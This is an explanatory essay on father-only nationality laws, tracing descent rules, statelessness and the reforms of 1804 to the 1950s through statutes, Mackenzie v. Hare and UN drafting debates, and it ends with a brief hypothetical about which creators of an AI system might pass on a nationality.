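# Father-only nationality laws, their reform, and the choice among the creators of an AI system

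## How nationality passes from parent to child

Nationality is the legal bond between an individual and a state. "Citizenship" means the same thing in international law, according to UNHCR's *Background Note on Gender Equality, Nationality Laws and Statelessness 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that the UN refugee agency now compiles with UN Women. Most people receive their nationality at birth, usually through a parent. For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, many states had a father-only rule, under which a father could pass his nationality to a child but a mother could not, or could do so only in exceptional cases. Most of the world has since adopted the either-parent rule, under which one national parent of either sex is enough, but the laws of 24 states still favor fathers.

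### What nationality does for its holder

A national can normally enter the state, live there and return after leaving. When a state takes nationality away, the consequences include the loss of citizens' rights and may include being unable to return to any country, according to *The Global State of Citizenship 2025* (2025), a survey of 191 states by GLOBALCIT, a research observatory at the European University Institute.

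Nationality also matters outside the state that grants it. A traveller in trouble can turn to the consulate of a state that recognises them as a national, and that state may take up the case with a foreign government (diplomatic protection). Other governments also treat arrivals differently depending on their passports. The legal scholar Dimitry Kochenov, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Is Citizenship a ‘Blood Aristocracy’ in Disguise?*, gives the example of a person born in Berlin with an Afghan passport, who could earn a doctorate in physics there and still need a visa for the United States. Kochenov regards the whole system as an inherited aristocracy, but even without accepting that view, one can see that the visa requirement in his example depends on the person's passport rather than their education.

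Political rights are the third benefit. States generally allow only nationals to vote or stand in national elections. Even the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which protects both rights, allows states to distinguish between citizens and non-citizens.

### Birthplace and descent

States grant nationality at birth in two ways, and most use both. A child can acquire nationality by birthplace (*jus soli*, "right of the soil") if born on the state's territory, or by descent (*jus sanguinis*, "right of blood") if a parent is a national.

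According to GLOBALCIT, about 43% of states grant nationality based on birth in their territory. Most states in the Americas do so without further conditions, while elsewhere the grant often depends on the parents' birthplace or residence status. The United States is the best-known example of the broader rule. On June 30, 2026, its Supreme Court struck down a presidential order that would have excluded children whose parents were in the country unlawfully or temporarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the majority traced the American rule to English common law, under which anyone born in the king's dominions owed him allegiance and received his protection.

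Every state in the GLOBALCIT survey grants nationality by descent to at least some children born abroad to its nationals, and over half do so without restriction. Even where birthplace is the official rule, nationality often passes from parent to child in practice. Kochenov points out that most babies born in the United States have at least one American parent.

A person who does not acquire a nationality at birth can apply for naturalisation later, but states require seven years of residence on average, and one in four requires ten or more. Kochenov estimates that under 2% of people ever change nationality after birth, so the rules in force on the day of birth determine nationality for nearly everyone.

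### Descent, step by step

An official deciding whether a child has the state's nationality by descent must establish four things. The examples below come from UNHCR's background note unless another source is cited.

The official begins with legal parentage, meaning who the law counts as the child's mother and father. For married couples this is usually automatic. An unmarried father often has to recognise the child formally, and Lebanon requires this even though a Lebanese father can otherwise pass on his nationality in every situation. Legal parentage can differ from biological parentage, since an adoptive parent can have it and a biological father whom no document names may lack it. The preference for fathers can even reverse when the parents are unmarried. A child born outside Kiribati acquires its nationality from a Kiribati father if the parents are married, and from a Kiribati mother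 if they are not.

The official next checks the parent's nationality, usually on the date of birth. Under a father-only rule, only the father's nationality counts. A rule that counts either parent takes very little drafting. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes a person a citizen by birth if either the mother or the father is a citizen on the day the person is born, whether or not the birth takes place in Kenya. Under the earlier constitution, mothers and fathers had equal rights over children born in the country, but only fathers could pass nationality to children born abroad.

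Many states add further conditions. Under the most common, which GLOBALCIT finds in about 20% of states, a parent born abroad cannot pass nationality to a child also born abroad, or can do so only after a period of residence in the home state. Others concern paperwork, such as Brunei's requirement that a Bruneian father's child be on the birth register within six months. Italy, which had let nationality pass down through unlimited generations, added a more unusual condition in 2025. For children born abroad with another nationality, one of the new tests is whether a parent or grandparent holds, or held, only Italian nationality. The legal scholar Strumia (2025), in *Neither Soil, Nor Blood, Nor Money*, objects that officials will now have to check three generations for other nationalities, and that families will have a reason to hide them.

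Finally, the state confers nationality either automatically or on application. Automatic conferral makes the child a national from birth, even if the passport that proves it is issued years later. A child who depends on an application is not a national until somebody applies and an official agrees. Several states confer nationality automatically through fathers but require an application through mothers. In Sudan, a Sudanese father's child is a national at birth, but a Sudanese mother must apply, and she needs the father's permission while the marriage lasts. Brunei and Iran make the same distinction and leave applications through mothers to official discretion. An application procedure is still worth having, and UNHCR considers statelessness less likely where one is available. But the mother can only request what the father has by right, and applications can stall. In Nepal, many applications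 by children of Nepali mothers and foreign fathers remain pending for long periods.

### One family, three states

Suppose a married couple has a child in state C. The mother is a national of state A and the father is a national of state B. Like most states, C does not grant nationality to children just because they were born there.

Each state applies only its own law. The mother is the only parent connected with A, so if A has a father-only rule, the child does not get A's nationality and depends entirely on B for one. If A has an either-parent rule, the child is a national of A whatever B decides. B's choice between the two rules makes no difference to this family, because the father is B's national and a father passes on nationality under both.

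| | A has a father-only rule | A has an either-parent rule |
|---|---|---|
| B's nationality reaches the child | One nationality (B) | Two nationalities (A and B) |
| B's nationality does not reach the child | No nationality | One nationality (A) |

The bottom row is less remote than it looks. UNHCR identifies five ways in which the father's side can fail:

- The father is himself stateless, so that he has no nationality to give.
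- His state's law does not cover the case, for instance because the child was born abroad or out of wedlock.
- Nobody knows who the father is.
- He cannot complete the formalities, because he has died, because events have separated him from the family, or because the documents are too hard to obtain.
- He is unwilling to complete them.

In the last two cases, there may be nothing wrong with B's law. The child is stateless because A's law made the child's nationality depend entirely on the father's paperwork, even though the mother was present and had a nationality of her own.

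Many father-only states make exceptions for some of these failures, but the exceptions tend to be narrow. Jordan lets a mother pass on her nationality if the father is stateless, is of unknown nationality or has not established legal parentage, but only if the child is born in Jordan. A child born in C would not benefit. Nor would a child whose father has a known nationality and established legal parentage but never registers the birth.

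If C granted nationality to every child born on its soil, that would hide the problem, because each cell of the table would gain one nationality and none would be empty. Similarly, Barbados grants nationality to every child born there, so the mother's disadvantage appears only when she gives birth abroad.

One argument for father-only rules is that if every state applied one and every father's nationality reached his child, each child would have exactly one nationality. Governments once cared a great deal about this, and the preamble to the 1930 *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Law*, concluded at The Hague, describes the ideal as the abolition of both statelessness and double nationality. Dual nationality raised real difficulties, such as divided loyalties in wartime and the question of which state could protect a dual national. The Convention addressed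 the question of protection by providing that a state may not give diplomatic protection to its national against another state of which that person is also a national.

This argument supports counting only one parent, but it doesn't support choosing the father, since a mother-only rule would work just as well. It is also weaker than it used to be, because states have largely stopped treating dual nationality as an evil. According to GLOBALCIT, over 90% of states restricted it in some way in 1960, and by 2024 half accepted it fully.

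### Statelessness

The child in the table's empty cell is stateless. A 1954 treaty defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national "under the operation of its law". Goodwin-Gill observes in *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* that this definition is awkward to apply, because it seems to require claimants to prove that they are not nationals of any state that might have claimed them.

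UN officials had described the consequences a few years earlier. According to Goodwin-Gill, stateless people in the late 1940s needed international agreement on matters that nationals could take for granted: freedom of movement, residence, the right to practise a trade, education, relief and social security. Above all, they needed identity documents, consular services and some legal status.

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025, but says the true number is probably much higher because many stateless populations are unregistered. About 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality that year, about 1% of the estimated total. Father-only rules are one of several causes of statelessness. Kochenov also mentions the break-up of states and the deliberate withdrawal of nationality.

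Kochenov doubts that statelessness is always worse than having a bad passport. He notes that some migrants throw away their passports because recognised statelessness can lead to a new nationality faster. That may well be true of adults who reach a country with a working recognition procedure, but this route offers much less to a newborn in a country without one.

### Who sets the rules

Under Article 1 of the 1930 Convention, each state determines under its own law who its nationals are, and other states must recognise the result so far as it is consistent with treaties, custom and generally recognised principles. States have this freedom because they must admit their nationals, protect them and allow them to vote, and few governments would let a foreign legislature add to the people they owe these duties. But it also leaves gaps between national laws. In the family above, A and B can each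 apply their own statutes correctly and still leave the child without a nationality.

Human rights law limits states' freedom to set nationality rules but does not remove it. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which comes first among the treaty texts in UNHCR's *Extracts relating to nationality and statelessness*, gives everyone the right to a nationality and forbids states to deprive anyone of it arbitrarily. Goodwin-Gill records that an early draft by the French jurist René Cassin also declared a duty on the United Nations and its members to prevent statelessness. The adopted article omits that duty and does not identify which state must grant nationality, so a stateless child has no particular state to claim it from.

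Later treaties partly fill this gap. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges states to implement a child's right to acquire a nationality, in particular where the child would otherwise be stateless. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires equal rights for women and men over their children's nationality. The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) gives a person with no right to any other nationality the right to that of the state of birth, which is C in the example.

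Which children these fallbacks protect depends on their wording. The 1930 Convention had already provided that a child born to parents "having no nationality, or of unknown nationality" may obtain the nationality of the state of birth. That does not help the child in C, whose mother has a known nationality but cannot pass it on. The American Convention covers this case because its fallback depends on the child's position instead of the parents'.

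It is debatable how far such a duty binds states that have not signed such a treaty. Worster, in *Customary International Law Requiring States to Grant Nationality to Stateless Children*, argues that custom now requires every state to grant nationality to children born on its territory who would otherwise be stateless. GLOBALCIT reports only that "many" countries make some provision for such children or for foundlings, which suggests that practice is still uneven. De Groot and Marrero González (2024), in *Steps Towards a Realisation of the Right to Have a Nationality*, reviewed the standards relevant to European countries and concluded that national governments and courts have less and less discretion.

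### The question about AI systems

No state gives an AI system nationality by descent, so the question of which of its makers should pass one on is hypothetical. The question also assumes that an AI system could hold rights, since residence, protection and a vote mean nothing to an entity that can hold none. Even on that assumption, the first of the four steps, legal parentage, is difficult because the laws described above refer to a mother and a father. An AI system has engineers who designed and trained it, a company that employed them, and perhaps a lead lab and collaborating labs, and these may belong to different states. A "creator" here means any of them that might count as a parent. A sole-creator rule would let only one kind of creator, such as the employer or the lead lab, pass on nationality, while an either-creator rule would let any qualifying creator do so. The sole-creator rule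 resembles a father-only rule in form. Whether it would have the same fault depends on what was wrong with preferring fathers, and on whether the reasons states gave for that preference have any counterpart among engineers, companies and labs.

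## 1804 to 1920: the husband and father decides for the family

In the nineteenth century, states that passed nationality through fathers usually also made a wife's nationality follow her husband's, a rule known as dependent nationality. A woman who married a foreigner lost her own nationality and normally received his. Together, the two rules gave each family a single nationality, determined by the husband. If he later changed his nationality, his wife's and young children's generally changed too.

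The father-only rule for children often had no separate effect, because the law gave a wife her husband's nationality. When married parents shared a nationality, counting only the father gave the same result as counting either parent. The rule mattered where a married woman had kept a separate nationality, as British women did until 1870 and American women living in the United States did until 1907.

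### The statutes

| Country and laws | A woman national who marries a foreigner | A child born in marriage |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1804 | Takes his nationality; from 1889, stays French if the marriage does not confer it | French through the father |
| Britain, 1730, 1870 and 1914 | Becomes an alien (from 1870) | British if born on British territory; if born abroad, only through the father |
| United States, 1855 and 1907 | Takes his nationality (from 1907) | Generally a citizen if born in the country; if born abroad, only through the father |
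| Italy, 1912 | Loses Italian nationality if the marriage gives her his | Italian through the father, and through the mother in exceptional cases |
| Germany, 1913 | Loses German nationality | German through the father |

Under Article 10 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a child born abroad to a Frenchman was French. Criminocorpus, an online museum, reproduces the code's successive versions in *Le code civil* (2024). Under Article 12, a foreign woman who married a Frenchman took his status. Article 19 likewise gave a Frenchwoman who married a foreigner her husband's status. If her foreign husband died, she became French again provided she lived in France. A widow living abroad needed the government's permission to return and had to declare that she meant to settle in France.

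France could take away a woman's nationality when she married a foreigner, but it could not make her husband's state accept her, so marriage could leave her stateless. The legislature corrected this in 1889. Article 19, in the version Criminocorpus gives for that year, let a Frenchwoman stay French if her marriage did not give her her husband's nationality. A foreign woman who married a Frenchman still became French automatically, while a foreign man who married a Frenchwoman could only apply for naturalisation, after a year of authorised residence.

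French law also began to count mothers for some purposes. From 1889, a person could reclaim French nationality if either parent had lost it. From 1893, according to the text in Criminocorpus, a child born in France to foreign parents was French if one of them had also been born there. But if that parent was the mother, the child could decline French nationality on reaching adulthood.

Under English common law, birth within the king's allegiance was the only way to become a subject, according to the Home Office's *Nationality of Children Born Abroad of British Parents*, a memorandum of about 1921. Parliament introduced descent by statute. An Act of Queen Anne's reign covered "the Children of all natural-born Subjects" born abroad, without specifying fathers. Parliament settled doubts about its meaning in the 1730 Act, reprinted as the British Parliament's *Naturalizing foreign protestants*.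 Under that Act, a child born abroad qualified if the father was a natural-born subject on the date of birth. Parliament extended the principle to grandchildren in 1772 and cut it back to one generation in 1914.

American law went through the same sequence. In 1790, the US Congress granted citizenship to "the children of citizens" born abroad, and mentioned fathers only to exclude children whose fathers had never lived in the country. Congress's 1855 statute, *An Act to secure the Right of Citizenship to Children of Citizens*, covered only people "whose fathers" were citizens. In both countries, the first wording could have included a citizen mother's child, and the legislature later ruled that out. Legislators may have thought they were spelling out what everyone already understood, and the 1730 Act is framed as an explanation of the earlier one. Still, each legislature chose to write a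 father-only rule after the country had gone some years without one.

Britain adopted dependent nationality late, with the Naturalization Act of 1870, which is in Heraldica's *British laws on nationality*. Before that, marriage to an alien did not affect a British woman's nationality at common law, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number 386* explains. Section 10 of the Act made a married woman a subject of whatever state her husband belonged to "for the time being". Section 17 defined "disability" as the status of an infant, lunatic, idiot or married woman, and only a person free of disability could renounce British nationality or give it up by becoming naturalised elsewhere. A wife could therefore neither keep her nationality when her husband changed his nor change it on her own. Her decisions could affect her children's nationality only once she was a widow.

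The British Parliament kept most of these rules in the *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act, 1914*, but relaxed some of them. If a husband gave up British nationality during the marriage, his wife could now declare that she wished to keep hers. A woman who had become an alien by marriage did not regain British nationality when her husband died or the marriage ended, but she could apply for naturalisation without the usual period of residence, for a fee of no more than five shillings. The Act also protected children from statelessness. When a parent lost British nationality, the child kept it unless another country's law naturalised the child. Wives had no equivalent protection, so a British woman who married a stateless man became an alien even though he had no nationality to give her.

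In the United States, the 1855 Act gave citizenship to the foreign wives of citizens but did not cover American women who married foreigners. Before 1907, such a woman kept her citizenship if the couple continued to live in the country, according to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine. Congress changed this with *An Act In reference to the expatriation of citizens* (1907), under which an American woman who married a foreigner took his nationality wherever the couple lived. When the marriage ended, she could resume her citizenship by staying in the United States, by returning there, or by registering with a consul within a year. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy organisation, notes that American men who married foreigners kept their citizenship.

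Italy's Law 555 of 1912 passed nationality from father to child. Under its first article, a mother's nationality counted only if the father was unknown or stateless, or if his own state's law did not give the child his nationality. It is less clear that this last exception helped a child whose father could pass on his nationality but never completed the paperwork. In a bill to amend the law, *Modifica dell'articolo 10 della legge 13 giugno 1912, n. 555, sulla cittadinanza*, Zanotti Bianco, Pannullo and colleagues (1956) told the Italian Senate that a married woman could not take a nationality different from her husband's, even if the couple had separated. *Women's Citizenship*, from the Italian Consulate in Brisbane, traces wives' dependence on their husbands' nationality to the Civil Code of 1865 and dates its end to 1983.

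Under Article 12, a minor also lost Italian nationality when the father became a foreign national, even if the mother was Italian at the birth and remained so. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Circolare n. 9* (2001) still treated that loss as final, because the Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling in favor of mothers had not changed Article 12.

Under section 4 of Germany's nationality law of July 22, 1913, a German man's legitimate child took his nationality at birth, and a German woman's illegitimate child took hers. Under the same law, a foreign woman became German by marrying a German man, and a German woman lost her nationality by marrying a foreigner.

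### *Mackenzie v. Hare*

Ethel Mackenzie took her case to the US Supreme Court and lost, in *Mackenzie v. Hare* (1915). She was born in California and had always lived there. In August 1909, she married Gordon Mackenzie, a British subject who also lived in California and intended to stay. California later gave women the vote, and in January 1913 she tried to register in San Francisco. The election commissioners refused, saying she had stopped being an American citizen when she married.

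She first argued that Congress had meant the 1907 Act to apply only to citizens living abroad, citing the committee report and the history of the bill. Justice McKenna, writing for the Court, replied that the text had no geographical limit and that judges could not add one. The Act also provided for a woman who was living in the United States when her marriage ended, which would be odd in a law meant only for couples abroad.

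Her second argument was that the Constitution did not allow Congress to take away citizenship she had held from birth, except with her consent or as punishment for a crime. In her view, consent meant emigrating with the intention of joining another state, and she had done neither. She also relied on an earlier ruling that the power to naturalise is a power to confer citizenship, not to remove it.

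The Court accepted much of this. It conceded that the government could not arbitrarily change someone's citizenship without that person's concurrence. But it held that Mackenzie had concurred by marrying voluntarily "with notice of the consequences". Congress could therefore treat marriage to a foreigner as equivalent to expatriation for as long as the marriage lasted. McKenna gave two reasons Congress might do so. The unity of husband and wife was an ancient legal principle, which could justify merging their identities and giving "dominance to the husband". And a citizen married to a foreigner might draw the government into embarrassments or disputes with other countries.

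The argument from consent is too broad, since Congress could use it to attach loss of citizenship to any lawful act, provided people knew the penalty beforehand. The Court answered this objection by saying that marriage to a foreigner raised matters of national importance. But an American man who married a foreigner also did so voluntarily, and he kept his citizenship even though his marriage could cause the same diplomatic trouble. Only the principle of marital unity, with the husband in charge, separates the two cases. The rest of the reasoning depends on that principle, which the opinion defends mainly by citing its age and observing that it had often protected the wife.

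### Children born outside marriage

The father's priority depended on marriage. Family law gave a husband authority over his legitimate children, but in common-law countries a child born outside marriage was *nullius filius*, "the child of nobody", and had no legal father from whom to take a status. Children born outside marriage therefore usually took their mother's nationality, as the German law of 1913 explicitly provided. In France, from 1889, such a child took the nationality of whichever parent's parenthood was legally established first, or the father's if one document or judgment established both.

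The American version developed through court rulings and official practice, and it had a racial purpose that the statutes do not show. *Illegitimate Borders*, Collins's 2014 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, traces this version to *Guyer v. Smith*, an 1864 dispute over fifty acres in Maryland. John Guyer, a white American, had bought the land in 1792, moved to the Swedish colony of St. Barthélemy, and left the property to his sons Benjamin and James. Their mother, Margaret, was reportedly of African descent. Two men then obtained the land from the state through a procedure for land held by aliens, so the sons' ownership depended on whether they were American citizens.

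The law in force covered foreign-born children of citizens and did not mention marriage. Guyer had been a citizen, he had lived in the United States, and nobody denied that he was the father. Maryland's highest court still ruled that the law did not cover illegitimate children. The only evidence of illegitimacy came from a witness who could not say whether the parents had married but believed they had not.

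The Maryland court could have relied directly on *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that people of African descent could not be citizens. That ruling was still formally good law, but the court did not mention it. Collins suggests this may be because the state had adopted a constitution abolishing slavery fifteen days earlier, though she acknowledges that the reason cannot be known for certain. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned *Dred Scott* in 1868, but the *Guyer* rule lasted well into the twentieth century. Officials relied on it in decisions about children born in Samoa to American fathers and in enforcing the laws excluding Chinese immigrants.

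Collins explains how a rule that did not mention race could exclude by race. Citizenship passed from father to child only within marriage, and the law and officials' practices decided which families counted as married. Some of those rules were openly racial. In other cases, officials applied unusually strict ideas of marriage and legitimacy when the child was not white. Collins does not claim that race was the only motive, and there is very little about race in the *Guyer* opinion. Her evidence is stronger for the later decisions, where the same rule repeatedly served to exclude people by race.

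Under the 1855 Act, a foreign wife became a citizen only if she "might lawfully be naturalized", which excluded women whom the naturalisation laws barred by race, as Prologue Magazine notes.

By the 1910s, officials were recognising children born abroad to unmarried American mothers as citizens, without any statutory authority. Married American mothers had no comparable right until 1934, so for some two decades an American woman who gave birth abroad could pass on her citizenship only if she was single.

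The idea that an unmarried mother determines her child's status had earlier been used to sustain slavery. In 1662, Virginia's assembly provided that a child would be enslaved or free according to the mother's condition, a principle known as *partus sequitur ventrem* ("the offspring follows the womb"). This departed from the English practice of tracing status through the father. The rule benefited slave owners, because a child born to an enslaved woman belonged to her owner even if the father was free or was the owner himself. Collins argues that *Guyer* brought the family-law principles that had sustained this system into citizenship law. A rule that counts only the mother therefore need not favor mothers, since its effect depends on what passes to the child and who gains from it.

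### Reasons for a single deciding parent

Lawmakers, judges and officials gave four main reasons for letting one person determine a family's nationality. Later courts examined several of these reasons closely, but documents from the time already show their weaknesses.

*Mackenzie* relied on family unity. A couple with one nationality cannot end up on opposite sides of a war, and neither spouse needs permission to live in the other's country. These are real advantages of a shared nationality, but they don't determine whether it should be the husband's or the wife's. Lawmakers could take the husband's priority for granted because the general law already denied wives independent legal capacity, as the British definition of "disability" shows.

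Another aim was one nationality per person. The Home Office memorandum describes a child born with two nationalities as owing allegiance to two sovereign states, with two sets of rights and duties, and concludes that the law should reduce such cases to a minimum. The officials were thinking of a British father's child born in a South American republic that gave its nationality to everyone born there. Ignoring the mother's nationality did nothing to prevent this, because the child's two nationalities came from the father and the birthplace. As a remedy, the Home Office defended stopping British nationality from passing through fathers for more than one generation.

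The same memorandum records officials' view that British families abroad tended to lose touch with the Empire, especially when the men married foreign women. If a foreign mother weakened a child's attachment to Britain, a British mother should presumably have strengthened it, yet under the father-only rule a British mother with a foreign husband could not pass on her nationality to a child born abroad.

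Allegiance and military service are the closest thing to a reason for choosing the father in particular. Britain's 1730 Act excluded foreign-born children whose fathers had been convicted of treason or were serving a hostile foreign prince, so the child's claim depended on the father's loyalty. France tied nationality to conscription in 1889. A young man born in France to a foreigner, and living there when he came of age, could decline French nationality only if he showed, among other things, that he had answered any call-up in his own country. The 1907 Act required American children living abroad to swear allegiance on reaching adulthood if they wanted the government's protection.

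States conscripted men, so they had a reason to care about a father's allegiance. But a father's service was only a rough guide to his child's. A Frenchwoman's son could serve in the army just as well as a Frenchman's son, and daughters weren't conscripted in either case. The American oath was arguably a better test, because it required a commitment from the person whose citizenship was in question.

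The remaining reason was ease of administration. In *Kelly v. Owen* (1868), the US Supreme Court said the 1855 Act was meant to let a wife's citizenship follow her husband's without any application for naturalisation. This saved paperwork for women who wanted American citizenship, but after 1907 women who wanted to keep it could lose it just as automatically. For children, ease of administration is, if anything, a reason to follow the mother's nationality, since officials can normally establish who gave birth more easily than who the father is.

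### From the empires to their colonies

European empires applied these rules overseas, and former colonies often kept them. The United States is the earliest large example. The US Supreme Court said in 1927 that British statutes on descent through the father had applied in the American colonies before the War of Independence. Congress continued to borrow from British law after independence. A federal court, in an opinion archived on OpenJurist, called the 1855 provision on foreign wives substantially a copy of a British Act of 1844.

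The rules also spread to colonies within the Empire. The New Zealand Gazette printed *The Naturalization Act, 1870* for the colony in February 1871, and New South Wales passed a similar provision on married women in 1898. Under the 1914 Act, a self-governing Dominion could decide whether to adopt the part on naturalisation, but the parts on birth and married women did not need to be adopted. The New Zealand Parliament's *British Nationality and Status of Aliens (in New Zealand)* (1923) declared certain imperial enactments in force there.

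Britain's rule gave nationality by birthplace to children born in the country and through the father to those born abroad. Kenya kept this combination until 2010, and Barbados still has it. The clearest French example is Lebanon, whose father-only nationality law is a decree that the French High Commissioner issued in 1925, under the Mandate. Colonial rule is only part of the explanation there, because the Ottoman nationality law of 1869 had also passed nationality through the father. Governments that kept an inherited rule for decades after independence also had the power to change it.

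Around 1910, Australian government lawyers doubted whether the 1870 rule on wives applied in Australia. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 391* records a minister's proposal to resolve the doubt in the wives' favor by having Parliament declare that a British woman who lived in Australia and married an alien was still a British subject for all purposes.

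## 1920 to 1958: married women gain a nationality of their own

A woman who lost her nationality by marrying a foreigner often went on living where she had before, but as a foreigner. Sunday Magazine's *Our All-American Aliens*, which revisits a magazine article of February 1922, describes American wives who might never have moved from the village where they were born and who became German, Italian or Russian overnight. If they went abroad, they could have trouble getting back in. Immigration History, an educational website, adds that the loss barred them from certain jobs and exposed them to detention and deportation. After American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, those who married foreigners lost that right too, as Ethel Mackenzie already had in *Mackenzie v. Hare*.

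Some wives became stateless because only their own country applied dependent nationality. Where only the husband's country applied it, a wife acquired a second nationality she had not asked for. The US government described both outcomes in a reply to a UN inquiry, published in the United Nations' *Comments of Governments on the Text of the Draft Convention* (1955).

### American reform, 1922 to 1934

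The US *Cable Act* (1922) largely abandoned dependent nationality. An American woman who married a foreigner now kept her citizenship unless she formally renounced it before a court. A foreign woman who married an American no longer became a citizen automatically, but she could apply for naturalisation after one year's residence instead of five.

The second change could leave women stateless if they came from countries that kept the old rule. A British woman who married an American in 1923 lost her British nationality under British law, and American law no longer made her a citizen. She was stateless until she had lived in the United States for a year and a court had naturalised her. Britain did not fix this until 1933, when Parliament let a wife stay British if she did not acquire her husband's nationality.

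The Cable Act also had two exceptions. An American woman who lived for two years in her foreign husband's country, or for five years anywhere outside the United States, was presumed to have given up her citizenship. And a woman who married a man "ineligible to citizenship" still lost hers outright. Naturalisation was then open only to white people and people of African descent, so the second exception applied mainly to the wives of Asian immigrants. Such a woman could not apply for naturalisation while the marriage lasted. If she was of Asian descent, her race could bar her even after the marriage ended, although she had been born American.

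The Act did not restore citizenship to women who had already lost it. They had to apply for naturalisation, and a woman living abroad first had to enter the country under the new immigration quotas. The US congressional report *Granting Nonquota Status to American-Born Women* argued that exempting these women from the quotas would help them resume their citizenship. The 1907 Act had let them do so without naturalisation once the marriage ended.

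American-born women of Japanese descent organised against the racial exception, and Lyon, in *Cable Act*, credits Suma Sugi's lobbying with the 1931 amendment. Congress had removed both exceptions by March of that year, according to the amended text, which a German law journal printed as the US Congress's *Bundes-Gesetz betreffend die Naturalisation und Staatsangehörigkeit der Ehefrauen* (1933). Women who had lost their citizenship by marriage could now regain it without any period of residence, and the courts could no longer refuse a woman citizenship because of her race if she had been a citizen at birth.

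Giving wives a separate nationality made the father-only rule more important. Between 1907 and 1922, an American woman with a foreign husband was a foreigner too, so her child born abroad had no American parent. After 1922, such a child had an American mother but was still not American.

The US Congress dealt with this in *An Act To amend the law relative to citizenship and naturalization* (1934). A child born abroad was now a citizen if the "father or mother or both" were citizens, provided the citizen parent had lived in the United States before the birth. If the other parent was foreign, the child also had to live in the United States for the five years before turning 18, and swear allegiance within six months of turning 21.

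These conditions applied to American fathers as well as American mothers. Before the Act, a child of an American father and a foreign mother was a citizen without having to live in the country. Mothers therefore gained a weaker right to pass on citizenship than fathers had held, and fathers with foreign wives were left with the same weaker right. The Act also set a three-year residence requirement for foreign spouses, replacing one year for wives and five for husbands.

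The Act covered only children born after it passed. In *Montana v. Kennedy* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that a man born abroad in 1906 to a foreign father could not claim citizenship through his American-born mother. The Act also did not mention children born outside marriage. According to the US State Department (2025), no American statute specifically addressed how such children acquired citizenship when born abroad until the Nationality Act of 1940 took effect in 1941.

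### The Hague and Montevideo

Governments at the 1930 Hague conference on nationality treated the married woman's position mainly as a conflict between national laws. Four articles of the resulting Convention dealt with it:

- Article 8 let a state take away a woman's nationality when she married a foreigner, but only if she acquired her husband's.
- Article 9 set the same condition for a wife who lost her nationality because her husband changed his during the marriage.
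- Under Article 10, a husband's naturalisation during the marriage did not change his wife's nationality without her consent.
- Under Article 11, a woman who had lost her nationality by marriage could recover it after the marriage ended only if she applied, and she then lost the nationality that the marriage had given her.

Article 8 was essentially the French rule of 1889 in treaty form. It would have protected a British woman who married an American, but a British woman could still lose her nationality against her will if her husband's country gave her his.

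Women's organisations lobbied the conference and demonstrated at The Hague. They objected that a treaty regulating dependent nationality would also give it international approval. One of the leading critics was Doris Stevens, an American suffragist who chaired the Inter-American Commission of Women, which governments of the Americas had created in 1928. The United States refused to sign. The conference's only step towards equality was to recommend that states study it.

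The criticism was fair, although the articles did help women who would otherwise have been stateless. In 1933, for example, the British Parliament made the change that Article 8 required but otherwise left dependent nationality in place for another fifteen years.

Stevens's Commission had more success in the Americas. In December 1933 it took a draft treaty and a report on women's legal position to a conference of American states in Montevideo. The resulting Convention on the Nationality of Women contained one substantive rule, that states should make no distinction based on sex in their nationality law or practice. On its plain meaning, the rule covered the nationality of children as well as wives, because a state that let fathers but not mothers pass on nationality was making a distinction based on sex.

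Nineteen of the twenty countries represented at Montevideo signed, and eleven had ratified by 1953, according to the Commission's delegate in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1953). She reported that marriage no longer cost women their nationality in any country in the Americas except one, where they lost it only if they gained another by marrying. Some governments had changed their laws without ratifying.

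This was a strong result for so broad a treaty, but the promise was easier to make in the Americas. Most states there granted nationality by birthplace, so a father-only rule mattered only for births abroad. Argentina's delegate later told the UN that marriage had no effect on women's nationality under her country's birthplace principle. European and Asian states that relied on descent had more to change in their laws.

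### Drafting a UN convention

In the late 1940s, the UN's Commission on the Status of Women asked for a convention on married women's nationality. According to a United Nations paper, the request went to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. The experts preferred to address married women's nationality as part of nationality law as a whole, and eventually declined to draft a separate treaty.

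Cuba's delegate, Miss Mañas, put a draft before the Commission in March 1953. It covered married *persons*, so it gave husbands and wives the same rights. She argued that consent to marry should not be treated as consent to change nationality. Some of the women's organisations that had helped with the draft also wanted to clarify the status of children whose parents had different nationalities. Mañas said that this should be studied later.

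New Zealand's delegate, Miss Young, replied that a convention could hardly be said to establish full equality unless women could pass on nationality by descent. She was right that this was missing, but she raised it as a reason to wait for the International Law Commission and did not propose an article on children.

Governments' comments on the first draft suggested that too few would accept equal treatment of husbands and wives. Cuba returned in 1954 with a narrower text on married women, and the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Hundred and Fifty-Ninth Meeting* (1954) records the argument that followed. The British delegate rejected "absolute equality" because the family was the basic unit of society, and defended the privilege that let foreign wives, but not foreign husbands, acquire British nationality on request. A year earlier, another British delegate had warned the Commission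 that special provisions for women often perpetuated discrimination against them.

Marie-Hélène Lefaucheux of France agreed that family unity mattered but could not see why states should preserve it through one sex rather than the other. She also distrusted measures that favored women, which in her experience seldom did more than compensate for unfavorable ones.

Haiti's delegate then pointed out that the draft had no provision on children's nationality. Mañas answered that the Commission had agreed the year before to settle the wife's position first. The Commission voted 14 to none, with three abstentions, to send the draft to governments again. Lebanon's delegate, explaining her abstention after the vote, said that as long as the husband was head of the household, his wife should take his nationality on marriage, but that she should be free to choose if he changed it later.

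By January 1955, fifteen governments had replied. Canada and Egypt said their laws already complied. Greece said its law made a wife follow her husband's nationality, and that amending it would take long preparation. In Haiti and the Philippines, a foreign wife became a national automatically, although in the Philippines she had to belong to a class eligible for naturalisation.

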